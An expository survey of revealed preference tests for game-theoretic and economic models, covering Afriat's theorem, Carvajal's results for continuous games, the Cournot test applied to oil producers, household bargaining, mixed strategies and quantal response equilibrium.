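Bossert and Sprumont compare their theorem with two older results in which almost any group behaviour is possible. McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can produce any pattern of strict choices from pairs, including cycles, if there are enough voters with suitable rankings. We can make x beat y by adding two voters who both prefer x to y. One ranks x first, y second, and then the other options in any order. The second ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters cancel each other out on every other pair, so repeating this for each pair gives the desired pattern.

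Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu obtained a similar result for markets in 1973 and 1974. They studied excess demand, the difference between what consumers want at given prices and what they already own. If consumers are rational, their total excess demand depends only on relative prices, varies continuously with them, and has a value of zero at those prices. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, and no price is too close to zero, any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some group of rational consumers.

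In all three cases, the analyst sees only the group's behaviour and may assume as many people as the explanation needs. But different information makes each theory testable. With majority voting, an analyst who knows that there were only two voters can rule out cycles, because a strict majority then requires both to agree. With trees, knowing that there are two players rules out nothing in the three-option case, but knowing the rules of the game rules out some behaviour.

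### What the analyst needs to know about the game

The table shows how many choice functions fit under different assumptions. The known trees are the two from the previous section. In one, player 1 ends the game or passes, and in the other, a diner chooses between two restaurants.

| What the analyst assumes | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One person with an ordering | 6 | 24 |
| A known tree with known players | 8 | 56 |
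| An unknown tree with one end point per option | 12 | 264 |
| Any tree | 24 | 20,736 |

The test's power depends on what the analyst knows about the game. An analyst who knows nothing about the rules should look for evidence about them before collecting more menus. A constitution, a contract or the minutes of a meeting may show who could propose options, who could reject them and in what order. If the evidence establishes the game tree but not who moved at each node, the analyst can treat every node as a separate player. That test is valid whoever moved, but it misses inconsistencies between one person's decisions at different nodes, like those of the cake buyer.

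Bossert and Sprumont's theorem is mainly a warning about limited data, and it does little to undermine game theory as economists usually apply it. A model of an auction or a negotiation specifies the rules, and once they are fixed, backward induction excludes most records of choices. The claim that people played some unspecified game is much weaker, similar to the claim that one person has a consistent preference over options that the analyst may redescribe after seeing the choices.

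The theorem undermines a common way of explaining what firms, ministries and other organizations do. If a ministry makes a strange decision, an analyst can always attribute it to a hidden game among its officials. Since every possible record of choices fits some game, a good fit is no evidence that the officials played that game. The explanation becomes testable only if the analyst finds independent evidence of the rules and uses them to predict new choices.

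It would also be wrong to conclude from inconsistent group choices that a member of the group is confused. Mia and Tom's joint choices violate alpha, even though each has a stable ranking and correctly predicts what the other will do. An observer would have to watch Mia choose alone to find out whether she is consistent.

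## Testing with prices, quantities and other continuous choices

A household deciding how much rice to buy, or a country deciding how much oil to pump, chooses an amount instead of an item from a short list. Each menu then contains infinitely many options, but the analyst still sees only a few choices. Whether those choices can contradict a theory depends mostly on what the analyst knows about payoffs. Prices and purchases can be enough to reject the hypothesis that a shopper has consistent preferences, but observed choices in a general game with continuous actions can hardly ever rule out equilibrium play.

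### Afriat's theorem

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether a consumer's purchases maximize some utility function. Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans in each of two weeks, at these prices per kilo.

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Basket bought | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $1 | Basket 1: 3 kg rice, 3 kg beans | $6 | $5 |
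| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | Basket 2: 4 kg rice, 1 kg beans | $9 | $6 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought basket 2 and had a dollar left for more food. If more is always better, the shopper prefers basket 1. Buying basket 2 in week 2 doesn't contradict this, because basket 1 then cost $9 and the shopper spent only $6.

Now suppose rice had cost $2 and beans $1 in week 2, and the shopper still bought basket 2. Both baskets would have cost $9, so the shopper would have revealed that basket 2 is at least as good as basket 1, which would contradict the choice in week 1. The test needs the assumption that more is better, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

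Afriat replaced the search for a whole utility function with a search for two numbers per observation. Let uₖ be the utility of the basket bought in week k, and let mₖ, which must be positive, be the value of an extra dollar that week. If each extra kilo adds less utility than the one before, the utility of any other basket s is at most uₖ plus mₖ times its extra cost at week k's prices:

uₛ ≤ uₖ + mₖ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket k, both at week k's prices).

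The prices in the table give u₂ ≤ u₁ − m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3m₂. One solution is u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and m₁ = m₂ = 1. With the alternative prices, the second inequality becomes u₁ ≤ u₂, which contradicts the first because m₁ is positive.

A solution also provides a utility function. Here, the utility of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is the smaller of r + b − 5 and r + 2b − 6. With $6 to spend in week 1, r + b is at most 6, so utility is at most 1, and basket 1 reaches that maximum. In week 2, r + 2b is at most 6, so utility is at most 0, and basket 2 reaches that maximum.

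Afriat's theorem states that some utility function that increases with every good explains the purchases if and only if these inequalities have a solution. An equivalent condition is the generalized axiom, which requires that if a chain of choices reveals basket x to be at least as good as basket y, the shopper never buys y when x is strictly cheaper than y. N observations give N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, which a linear program can solve. As Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, purchases that fit any such utility function also fit one that is continuous and concave. Finitely many purchases therefore cannot refute the assumption of diminishing returns that motivates the inequalities.

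### Equilibrium play on a continuous range

Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, asked how much of this carries over to games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, such as hours of work. Each observation consists of every player's choice and the lower and upper limits on that choice. Carvajal used partial rationalization as the standard.

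If players could be indifferent among all their actions, any choices would fit the theory. Carvajal therefore requires each player's utility to be continuous and strongly concave in the player's own action. Given what the others do, utility then has a single peak and falls on either side of it. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share a garden. Ana may work between 2 and 8 hours, and she works 6 when Ben works 3. Her peak must be at 6, because she could have worked more or less. Whenever Ben works 3 hours, she should therefore work 6 if she can, and otherwise the permitted number closest to 6. If her upper limit falls to 5, she should work 5.

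Carvajal states these requirements as three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for equilibrium play. One is the weak axiom, applied with the other players' actions held fixed. The other two require a player to choose the nearest limit when the limits exclude the peak.

All three conditions compare only observations in which everyone else made exactly the same choices. If Ben works 3 hours one week and 3 hours and 1 minute the next, nothing that Ana does can violate them. The proof of sufficiency shows why. A continuous curve through the observed points gives Ana's best number of hours for each number that Ben might work, and her utility falls with the square of her distance from the curve. Ben's utility is constructed in the same way, so every observed pair of choices is an equilibrium.

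If the two neighbours picked their hours at random from a continuous range, the probability of either repeating a number exactly would be zero, so they would be certain to pass the test. Carvajal concludes that the test has no power, and that no stronger test exists without further assumptions, because the three conditions already capture everything the theory implies. Requiring each observed equilibrium to have no others close to it doesn't give the test power.

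This conclusion applies to data that the analyst doesn't control. An experimenter can create the missing repetitions by fixing Ben's hours at the number he chose when both were free, then checking whether Ana makes the same choice as before. People also tend to choose round numbers, so exact repetitions are more common in practice than in the theorem.

The hypothesis that a group chooses efficiently excludes even less. Carvajal shows that for any finite record of choices, there are strongly concave utility functions that make every observed choice Pareto optimal. Two players with such functions cannot have opposed interests everywhere, but it is enough for one player's interests to conflict with the others' at the observed points.

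The full standard, which requires the observed points to be all of a game's equilibria, excludes more. Carvajal describes unpublished work from 1999 by Zhou, who studied two players choosing from fixed intervals and asked when a finite set of points could be all the equilibria of a game. Some sets fail because any continuous best-reply curves through them would also have to cross somewhere else. As with other full tests, a failure may mean only that the players did not reach every equilibrium.

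### Assumptions that sharpen the test

Theory sometimes suggests how one player's action affects another's incentives. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when the other does more, and strategic substitutes if the player wants to do less. With complements, Carvajal's test has an additional condition that applies even when no action is repeated. If Ben works more than before, Ana must work at least as much as before, unless her upper limit prevents it. With substitutes, Ana must meet the same requirement when Ben works less than before.

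Random choices can now fail the test. If both neighbours always have the same limits and pick their hours at random, their choices fit complements only if their hours rise and fall together. This happens half the time with two observations and one time in 120 with five. However, the test assumes both equilibrium play and complements, so a failure may mean only that one neighbour prefers to work less when the other works more.

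Another possible assumption is that players care only about an aggregate of the others' actions. The analyst can then compare any two observations with the same aggregate. But a continuous total almost never repeats exactly either, so the test gains power only if many different combinations of actions produce the same aggregate. For example, donors to a project that costs $100 might care about other people's gifts only up to that amount. The analyst could then compare all observations in which the others gave at least $100.

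Later work tests for strategic complementarity without measuring marginal utility. In *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2017) use an ordinal property called single-crossing differences, which means that a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one still prefers it when the other players raise their actions. They characterize the observed choices that are consistent with this property, extend the test to equilibrium play in games with complements, and use it to predict equilibria in new situations. The basic test requires repeated observations of the same group, so they also give a version for data on many different groups.

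In *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025) test for pure-strategy equilibrium in games where each player's best reply moves in a known direction as the others' actions change. They make minimal assumptions about unobserved differences between groups, and none about which equilibrium a group reaches when there are several. To keep the calculation manageable, they use column generation, which adds possible patterns of behaviour to a linear program only as they are needed.

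### The Cournot test

In a Cournot market, a few firms sell the same good. Each chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. The predicted outputs form a Nash equilibrium. Payoffs are much more restricted than in Carvajal's general game, because each firm's payoff is revenue minus cost.

In *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) assume that the analyst sees the price and each firm's output on several dates. Each firm's cost function stays the same across dates, but demand may change in any way as long as each date's demand curve never slopes upward. Unlike in Sprumont's setting, where preferences stay fixed and the available actions change, the available actions here stay fixed and demand changes the payoffs.

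These assumptions alone exclude almost no records. Carvajal and colleagues prove that if no firm produces the same amount twice, every record is consistent with some cost and demand functions. The model becomes testable if we also assume that costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much to produce as the one before.

To see why, consider a firm that sells one more unit. It receives the price P, but the extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. If the price falls by s for each extra unit, a firm with output Qᵢ loses sQᵢ. At the best output, the net gain equals the firm's marginal cost cᵢ, so P − sQᵢ = cᵢ, or

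(P − cᵢ) / Qᵢ = s.

All the firms face the same demand curve, so s is the same for all of them. A firm with twice the market share of another must therefore earn twice the markup over marginal cost. Since both charge the same price, the larger firm can't have the higher marginal cost.

The test looks for non-negative marginal costs, one for each firm on each date, that satisfy two conditions:

- Common ratio: on each date, (P − cᵢ) / Qᵢ is the same non-negative number for every firm.
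- Co-monotonicity: if a firm produces more on one date than on another, its marginal cost is at least as high on the date when it produces more.

Carvajal and colleagues prove that a record fits the Cournot model with convex costs if and only if such numbers exist. From these numbers, the analyst can draw a straight demand line for each date that passes through the observed price and total output and slopes downward at the common ratio. The analyst can also draw an increasing marginal cost curve for each firm through that firm's numbers. Every firm's observed output then maximizes its profit. Both conditions are linear in the unknown costs, so the test is a linear program.

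They give the following example of a record that fails.

| | Price | Output of firm A | Output of firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 4 | 60 | 110 |
| Date 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

1. On date 1, firm A's marginal cost can't exceed the price of 4.
2. On date 2, firm A produces less, so its marginal cost is still at most 4. Its markup is therefore at least 6.
3. On date 2, firm B produces twice as much as firm A, so its markup must be at least 12. But the price is only 10, so firm B's marginal cost would have to be negative.

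Both firms cut output between the two dates and the price rose, which might make a regulator suspect collusion. If costs are convex, the test rules out the innocent explanation that the firms were playing a Cournot equilibrium while demand changed. Without convexity, the data would be consistent with Cournot equilibrium, because firm A's marginal cost could be above 5 at an output of 50 and below 4 at an output of 60. If the price on date 1 had been 5 or more, the data would be consistent with Cournot equilibrium even with convex costs.

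The same reasoning works as an algorithm for larger records. The analyst starts by setting the upper bound on every marginal cost equal to the price, its highest possible value, then lowers these bounds wherever one of the two conditions requires it. If a bound falls below zero, the record fails. If the record fits, the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are dates and gives the highest marginal costs consistent with the data.

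The test remains valid even if the data omit some firms, because those firms' output only shifts the demand that the observed firms face.

Sometimes the test does not even need prices. Suppose firm A's output falls from 20 to 15 while firm B's rises from 15 to 16, and demand always slopes strictly downward. Firm A is larger on the first date, so it has the lower marginal cost. It then contracts while firm B expands, so it should still have the lower marginal cost on the second date. But firm B is now larger, which requires firm B to have the lower marginal cost. Carvajal and colleagues show that this argument still works if all firms experience the same unobserved change in costs, as long as the change is itself convex. In that case, the data are consistent with the model exactly when such comparisons form no cycles, a condition much like the generalized axiom. Dziewulski and colleagues found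 that in many models of utility maximization, a ban on cycles is easy to derive as a necessary condition and is very often sufficient too.

Convex costs have the opposite effect in a market where each firm knows only its own efficiency. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) includes a Cournot example where the prediction is that more efficient firms produce more. If costs are convex and expected revenue is concave, the equation for a firm's best output always implies this prediction, so output data can't contradict it. If marginal costs may decline, some distributions of output violate the prediction.

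### Oil producers

Carvajal and colleagues applied their test to the world oil market, using monthly production from January 1973 to April 2009. The data cover 12 members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and seven other producers, including the United States, Norway and China. They tested every combination of a given number of countries over short periods, so that costs would have little time to change. For pairs of OPEC members over three months, 8,138 of the 28,644 tests rejected the model. The table shows the percentage of tests that rejected the model, rounded to the nearest whole number.

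| Countries tested together | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OPEC members | 28 | 65 | 90 |
| 3 OPEC members | 54 | 89 | 99 |
| 6 OPEC members | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| All 12 OPEC members | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 other producers | 44 | 83 | 96 |
| 3 other producers | 75 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 other producers | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| All 7 other producers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rejection rates must rise with more countries or months, because a larger record can pass only if every smaller record inside it also passes. But the model does badly even on small records. For six OPEC members over six months, it could explain fewer than one case in 10,000.

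These rates don't measure collusion. The producers outside OPEC failed more often than its members, although they belong to no comparable cartel. Output can also change because of a war, a pipeline repair or a government's budget, and the test doesn't account for errors in the production figures. The results are strong evidence against Cournot competition with stable convex costs, but they don't identify how producers behaved instead.

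Perfect collusion fits every possible record of prices and outputs. Suppose all firms have the same very low, constant marginal cost. The group's total profit then doesn't depend on how output is divided among the firms, and for each date the analyst can draw a demand curve that makes the observed total output the most profitable.

Data that pass the test may also come from firms that don't behave as the Cournot model assumes. Economists often describe a firm's market power by how much it expects total output to change when it changes its own. In a Cournot market, it expects a one-for-one change. If every firm instead expects three times that change, the ratio of markup to output is still the same for all firms, and the analyst can explain the same data with a flatter demand curve. The test can therefore check whether all firms have the same market power, but not how much they have.

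Information about demand can separate these cases. In another of their examples, two firms each produce 5/3 units at a price of 10, and the analyst knows that the price falls by at most 3 for each extra unit. Under Cournot competition, each firm's markup is then at most 5, so its marginal cost is at least 5. Later, one firm raises its output to 2 although the price is only 4. With convex costs, its marginal cost would still be at least 5, so this can't be a Cournot equilibrium. It is possible, however, if both firms expect total output to change by three times as much as their own. Each firm's markup at the price of 10 could then be 7, for example, which leaves a marginal cost of 3.

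### When other players affect budgets or tastes

In a Cournot market, a firm's opportunities depend on what its rivals produce. According to Carvajal and colleagues, Forges and Minelli (2009) extended Afriat's theorem to sets of affordable options that need not have straight edges or even be convex, and pointed out that it then applies to games in which each player's constraint depends on the others' actions. For example, when people fish in the same lake, each person's possible catch depends on how much the others take. To apply the extended theorem, the analyst must observe the whole constraint as well as the choice. The Cournot test needs a separate theorem because its data contain only one point on each demand curve.

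Other people may also affect what a person wants. In papers from 2008 and 2009, Rahul Deb studied consumers who care about one another's purchases. Krishnamurthy notes that if this concern can take any form, the conditions for equilibrium may always hold. Deb therefore considered only potential games, in which a single function of everyone's actions, the potential, rises exactly when a player benefits from changing their own action. Some models of traffic, in which drivers slow one another down on shared roads, are potential games.

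For Deb's test, the analyst observes prices and each player's purchases. The test resembles Afriat's, but has one number vₖ for the potential in each observation and a positive number mᵢₖ for each player i. For every pair of observations k and s,

vₛ ≤ vₖ + the sum over players of mᵢₖ × (extra cost of player i's basket s at the prices in k).

These inequalities have a solution if and only if the purchases are equilibria of some game with a concave potential that increases with every player's consumption. Finding a solution is again a linear program.

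Suppose the shopper who failed Afriat's test at the alternative prices has a neighbour who faces the same prices. If the neighbour buys the same baskets as the shopper, the inequalities become v₂ ≤ v₁ minus a positive number, and v₁ ≤ v₂. These cannot both hold, so the pair fails. If the neighbour instead buys 1 kilo of each food in week 1, then 2 kilos of rice and 3 of beans in week 2, the inequalities have a solution, such as v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 4. The pair passes, although the shopper fails when tested alone, because the neighbour's larger purchases may have changed what the shopper wanted.

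Krishnamurthy applies Deb's test to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from behaviour what a decision-maker is optimizing. In one example, several agents move around an area with sensors, and the analyst observes how far each agent stays from each sensor as the cost of moving away changes. Agents with no interest in the sensors choose their positions at random, while malicious agents try to avoid detection and take account of one another's positions. If the test's inequalities have a solution, the analyst can construct potential functions that the group may be maximizing. Other methods for several agents assume coordination and then estimate the agents' goals, whereas this one tests for coordination first. Even when agents pass, the analyst learns only a set of possible goals, and unrelated agents could also pass if there are few observations.

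### Households and bargaining

Household purchases often look inconsistent because two people with different tastes are deciding together. In 1988, Chiappori showed that an analyst can test whether a two-person household decides efficiently by using each person's working hours and the household's total consumption. Carvajal, by contrast, found that any record of choices on continuous ranges could have come from efficient decisions. Carvajal attributes the difference to Chiappori's assumptions that both members want more consumption and leisure and that they share a budget, so one person's gain uses up resources.

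Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen published a revealed preference test for such households in 2011. In the version that Krishnamurthy presents, the analyst observes prices, total purchases and a minimum amount that each member must have consumed, such as clothes that only one of them could wear. The household's choices are efficient for some utility functions if and only if the analyst can divide every basket between the members so that each member's shares satisfy the generalized axiom. The members' bargaining power may change between observations. Because the shares are unknown, the test becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Its binary variables record, for any two of a member's shares, whether the member has revealed one to be at least as good as the other.

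The shopper's inconsistent purchases could be efficient if they came from a couple. One partner might have consumed almost everything in week 1, and the other almost everything in week 2, in which case neither partner's consumption would violate the axiom. But if the analyst knows that they split every basket equally, each partner's share is a half-size copy of the inconsistent record, and the couple fails the test. Information about who consumed what is more useful here than a few extra weeks of totals.

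Nash bargaining is a stricter theory of how couples decide. Each person has a fallback, the utility they would get without an agreement, and the couple maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. If the fallbacks never change, the couple maximizes the same function of total purchases every week, as a single shopper would. Their totals must then satisfy the generalized axiom. The inconsistent record violates this axiom, so it rules out Nash bargaining with fixed fallbacks, even though the record fits efficient choice.

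If the fallbacks can vary without limit, the theory has no testable implications beyond efficiency. An extra dollar for one partner raises the product of the partners' gains over their fallbacks in proportion to m / (u − d), where m is the value of a dollar to that partner, u is their utility and d is their fallback. At the couple's best division, this ratio is the same for both. For any efficient division in which both partners have some bargaining power, the analyst can choose fallbacks that make the two ratios equal. Testing more than efficiency therefore requires evidence about the fallbacks, such as what each partner could earn living alone, or an experiment that sets the payments for failing to agree.

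## Random choices, errors and what a pass or a failure shows

The tests so far treat each choice as a comparison between outcomes, which doesn't work when players randomize. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player tosses a coin, so over many rounds they reach all four cells equally often. In each cell, one of them would rather have played the other action. Player 1's choice of U shows only that U was as good as D on average, given that player 2 was equally likely to play L or R. Mistakes cause a similar problem, because a player who chooses U by accident reveals no preference between U and D.

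### Observing the probabilities

Demuynck and Lauwers extend Sprumont's test to mixed strategies, in which each player chooses a probability for each action. They assume the observer can limit these probabilities and see which ones the players choose. In their example, player 1 may play U with any probability, while the observer limits the probability with which player 2 plays L.

| Observation | Allowed probability of L | Chosen probability of U | Chosen probability of L |
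|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theory under test is that the players are in a Nash equilibrium and maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Expected utility requires independence, which means that someone who prefers lottery x to lottery y must also prefer x mixed with a third lottery to y mixed with that lottery in the same proportions.

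Demuynck and Lauwers prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for full rationalization when the domain is closed, so that it includes the one-player menus inside every game form:

- Noncooperation: the players choose a combination of mixed strategies exactly when each player would choose their own strategy with everyone else's held fixed.
- Congruence: the analyst extends each player's revealed comparisons using independence as well as transitivity, and none of the resulting comparisons contradicts a strict one.

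For players who never randomize, independence drops out and the two conditions are equivalent to Sprumont's.

The data in the table fail. Player 1's expected gain from playing U instead of D is linear in the probability of L. In observation 1, player 1 could have played U less often, so the gain is not negative when L has probability 0.3. In observation 2, player 1 could have played U more often, so the gain is not positive when L has probability 0.42. Because the gain is linear, it can't be positive when L has probability 0.5. But in observation 3, player 1 chose to play U with probability 0.5 when 0.2 was available, which requires a positive gain.

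Observation 3 would fail even on its own, because player 1 also rejected a probability of 0.8, which requires a negative gain. An expected-utility maximizer who is willing to mix two actions must be indifferent between them, and so must accept every other mixture of them too. Anyone who settles on one mixture when all are available therefore fails the full standard. The three observations pass the partial standard, but only if player 1 is indifferent between U and D whatever player 2 does. The linear program in *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* is more useful for the partial standard. It looks for payoffs that make all the actions a player uses equally good and all the unused ones strictly worse, so data can fail this test only when players leave some actions unused.

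Observers usually see the actions that players draw, not the probabilities they draw them with. Demuynck and Lauwers suggest repeating the game to estimate the probabilities, although the test will sometimes reject players who fit the theory. The analyst could instead infer only that a player was willing to give the observed action some chance, but Demuynck and Lauwers expect this to exclude very little. They also suggest first screening out people who violate expected utility in simple choices between gambles, so that a later failure would be better evidence against equilibrium.

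### Errors that can explain any behaviour

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Players' expectations correctly account for the errors everyone else makes. Economists have often found that this model fits laboratory behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium.

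Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a good fit in one game may be no evidence for quantal response equilibrium. In any finite game with known payoffs, if players use every action at least occasionally, their behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium for some errors that average zero.

Suppose D is worth a dollar more than U on average, yet a player chooses U 80 percent of the time. An analyst can explain this by assuming that the player overrates U by $1.50 with probability 0.8, underrates it by $6 with probability 0.2, and always judges D correctly. These errors average zero. They make U look 50 cents better than D 80 percent of the time and $7 worse the rest of the time, which produces exactly the observed choices. The analyst can construct such errors for every other player too.

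The result still holds if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. If both restrictions apply, some behaviour no longer fits. Most applications go further and assume the logit form, in which the probability of action j is

e^(λuⱼ) / (e^(λu₁) + e^(λu₂) + …),

where uⱼ is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. As λ grows, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. With a single λ to adjust, the model often excludes most behaviour, but not in every game. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-by-three game in which one action is so unattractive that players almost never use it. The logit model then fits nearly any split between the other two, as long as the equilibrium action is at least as common as the alternative. They recommend that experimenters work out which outcomes the model could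 have explained before they report how well it fits.

### Comparisons that restore a test

As with Nash equilibrium, the remedy is to observe related games and assume that something stays the same across them. Haile and colleagues assume the errors have the same distribution when only the payoffs change. For a player with two actions, the probability of an action then can't fall when its expected advantage over the other rises. With more actions, the analyst lists them from the largest rise in expected payoff between the two games to the smallest. However many actions are taken from the top of this list, their total probability can't fall.

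In 2005, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed a different restriction, regular quantal response equilibrium. It requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones, which the analyst can check within a single game. It also requires players to choose an action more often when its own expected payoff rises and nothing else changes.

Another test, closer to Sprumont's approach, removes actions. If the errors for the remaining actions are unaffected, each of these actions must become at least as likely as before. This is the counterpart of alpha for random choice. The probabilities must also meet other conditions. Suppose a player picks action 3 ten percent of the time when actions 1, 2 and 3 are available, and 60 percent of the time when the only alternative is action 1 or the only alternative is action 2. Removing an action has made action 3 more likely, as required. But if action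 3 beats action 1 with probability 0.6, beats action 2 with probability 0.6 and beats both with probability 0.1, then it beats at least one of them with probability 0.6 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1, which is impossible. Observing one player with all three actions and with each pair gives nine such conditions.

In most games, removing some of one player's actions also changes what the others do, and therefore the expected payoffs of that player's remaining actions. Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which the other players' payoffs do not depend on that player's action, or in which that player moves first and the second player sees the move.

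### Whether a theory did produce the data

A theory can pass a test without being distinguishable from its rivals, as in an example from Kashaev and Salcedo. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and in some markets each would make a profit only if the other stayed out. Under Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, exactly one firm enters those markets. Under a theory in which firms are more cautious, both stay out because they fear meeting a competitor. If the analyst doesn't know how much competition reduces profits, the two theories can predict exactly the same frequencies of entry.

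The two theories can still predict different effects from a policy. Suppose the government offers firm 1 a subsidy for entering markets where firm 2 is absent. The subsidy can't leave more markets without a firm under Nash equilibrium, but it may under the cautious theory. This is because in some markets, firm 2 used to enter only because it knew that firm 1 never would. With the subsidy, firm 1 might enter, so both firms stay out.

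Kashaev and Salcedo prove that an analyst can tell such theories apart under certain conditions. The analyst must observe something that shifts each firm's own profits over a wide enough range, such as the distance from the market to an airline's existing network, and that affects behaviour only through profits. The proof also assumes that unobserved profit shocks are normally distributed and that firms never choose actions ruled out by repeated elimination of dominated ones. Any theory at least as strict as the assumption about dominated actions, including Nash equilibrium, is then discernible. If the observed shifter could also affect behaviour in other ways, Nash equilibrium would not be discernible even if the analyst knew every payoff, except where it predicts the same behaviour as the elimination of dominated actions.

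### How easily random choices pass

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) credits Bronars (1987) with introducing random choice as a benchmark for revealed preference tests. The analyst simulates people choosing at random from the same menus and counts how many pass. In that experiment on individual choice, simulated choices passed the generalized axiom 23 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the simulation method.

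For the two-by-two table with one choice per game form, 12 of the 64 possible records pass the full Nash test, so random choices pass 18.75 percent of the time. If the same players choose at random and independently in several tables, the chance that they pass on all of them is the product of the chances for each table. In the last column, the analyst may correct one recorded choice in the whole experiment.

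| Number of tables | Pass the full test | Pass the partial test | Pass the full test with one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75% | 25% | 93.75% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 6.25% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.66% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.39% | 2.1% |

If 40 pairs of players chose at random, about seven or eight would pass the test on any given table, but probably none would pass on all three tables.

Players who always choose an equilibrium when there is one are also less likely to pass as the number of tables grows. If players' strict preferences are random, a two-by-two table has exactly one equilibrium 75 percent of the time. These players would pass the full test on three tables only 42 percent of the time, because some tables have no equilibrium and others have a second one that the players don't choose. They would pass the partial test 67 percent of the time. The partial test is therefore better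 here, even though random choices pass it more often.

The benchmark also depends on what "random" means. Suppose player 1 picks U nine times in ten whenever it is available, and player 2 picks L nine times in ten, both without thinking about the game. They pass the full test on one table about 66 percent of the time. To allow for such habits, an experimenter can draw the simulated choices from the subjects' actual choices. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* uses this method, which it credits to Andreoni and Miller (2002).

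The economist Reinhard Selten measured a theory's predictive success as m = r − a, where r is the pass rate and a is the benchmark, the share of all possible records that the theory allows. If 75 percent of pairs pass the full test on one table, m is 0.75 − 0.1875, or about 0.56. A theory that allows every record, such as backward induction on an unknown tree, always scores zero. On one table, the partial test allows 6.25 percentage points more of the possible records than the full test, so it scores higher only if its pass rate is higher by more than that.

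### How far the data are from passing

A single mistake can make a long record fail, so analysts also report the smallest change that would make the data pass. For discrete choices, this can be the number of choices to correct. That number is almost useless on a single two-by-two table, where 48 of the 52 records that fail the full test would pass after one correction and the other four after two. One correction is always enough to pass the partial test. The measure becomes informative only with more data, and the analyst should recalculate the benchmark for each number of corrections. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) does this for tests of individual choice. Random choices pass one of its combined tests 0.05 percent of the time with no errors allowed, 0.4 percent with one and 1.4 percent with two.

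Counting the number of errors gives the same weight to a mistake that costs a cent and one that costs a hundred dollars. For purchases, Afriat proposed measuring how much of the budget the shopper wasted. The analyst counts one basket as revealed preferred to another only if the second cost at most some fraction of what the shopper spent, and lowers that fraction from one until the contradiction disappears. The rice and beans shopper who failed at the alternative prices bought one basket when the other cost the same. Any fraction below one removes this comparison, so even a tiny allowance for error would turn the failure into a pass.

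In a game, the corresponding measure is the most any player could have gained by switching actions. It requires some information about payoffs, because if they are completely unknown, the analyst can make every possible gain arbitrarily small by shrinking all the payoffs.

### What a laboratory failure rejects

Experimenters have often reported that people violate Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that most of these claims were premature because the experimenters had assumed the subjects' preferences. In one of his examples, a proposer divides 100 dollars with a responder. The proposer can offer an equal split, which the responder can't refuse, or offer 10 dollars and keep 90. If the responder rejects the 10 dollars, both get nothing.

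If both people care only about their own money, the proposer should offer 10 dollars and the responder should accept. This prediction combines five assumptions:

1. The responder prefers 10 dollars to nothing when the proposer keeps 90.
2. The responder acts on that preference.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or thinks them likely enough.
4. The proposer prefers keeping 90 dollars to an equal split.
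5. The proposer acts on that preference and on what they know.

In practice, many proposers offer much more than the minimum, and many responders reject small offers. This refutes the joint assumption that players care only about their own money and play the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the first part was already doubtful. With strict preferences, each player can rank the outcomes in six ways, so this experiment could be any of 36 games. If the responder prefers nothing to an insulting offer, and the proposer knows this, an equal split is the subgame-perfect outcome.

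Revealed preference tests drop the first and fourth assumptions, since they allow the players to have any preferences over the outcomes. They keep the assumption that people act on their preferences and the assumption about beliefs, that the proposer predicts correctly. They add the assumption that preferences stay the same when the experimenter changes the available actions.

Weibull cites evidence against this stability. In a 1999 experiment by Falk and colleagues, responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Suppose a responder rejects 10 dollars when the proposer could have offered 50, but accepts it when the proposer had no alternative. A proposer who wants money and understands this will offer the equal split in the whole game, but will keep 90 dollars if the responder can't refuse. These choices violate subgame consistency, as the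 matching threat record from Ray and Zhou's test does. The test would reject two people who know what they want and predict each other perfectly, because the responder's ranking depends on which branches the experimenter has removed.

The players may also see a different game from the one the experimenter has written down. Weibull points out that one person's preferences may depend on another's, as when someone is generous only towards generous people. Sometimes no consistent game exists. For example, if a younger sister always wants what her older sister wants, while the older sister always wants something different, no pair of fixed rankings describes them both.

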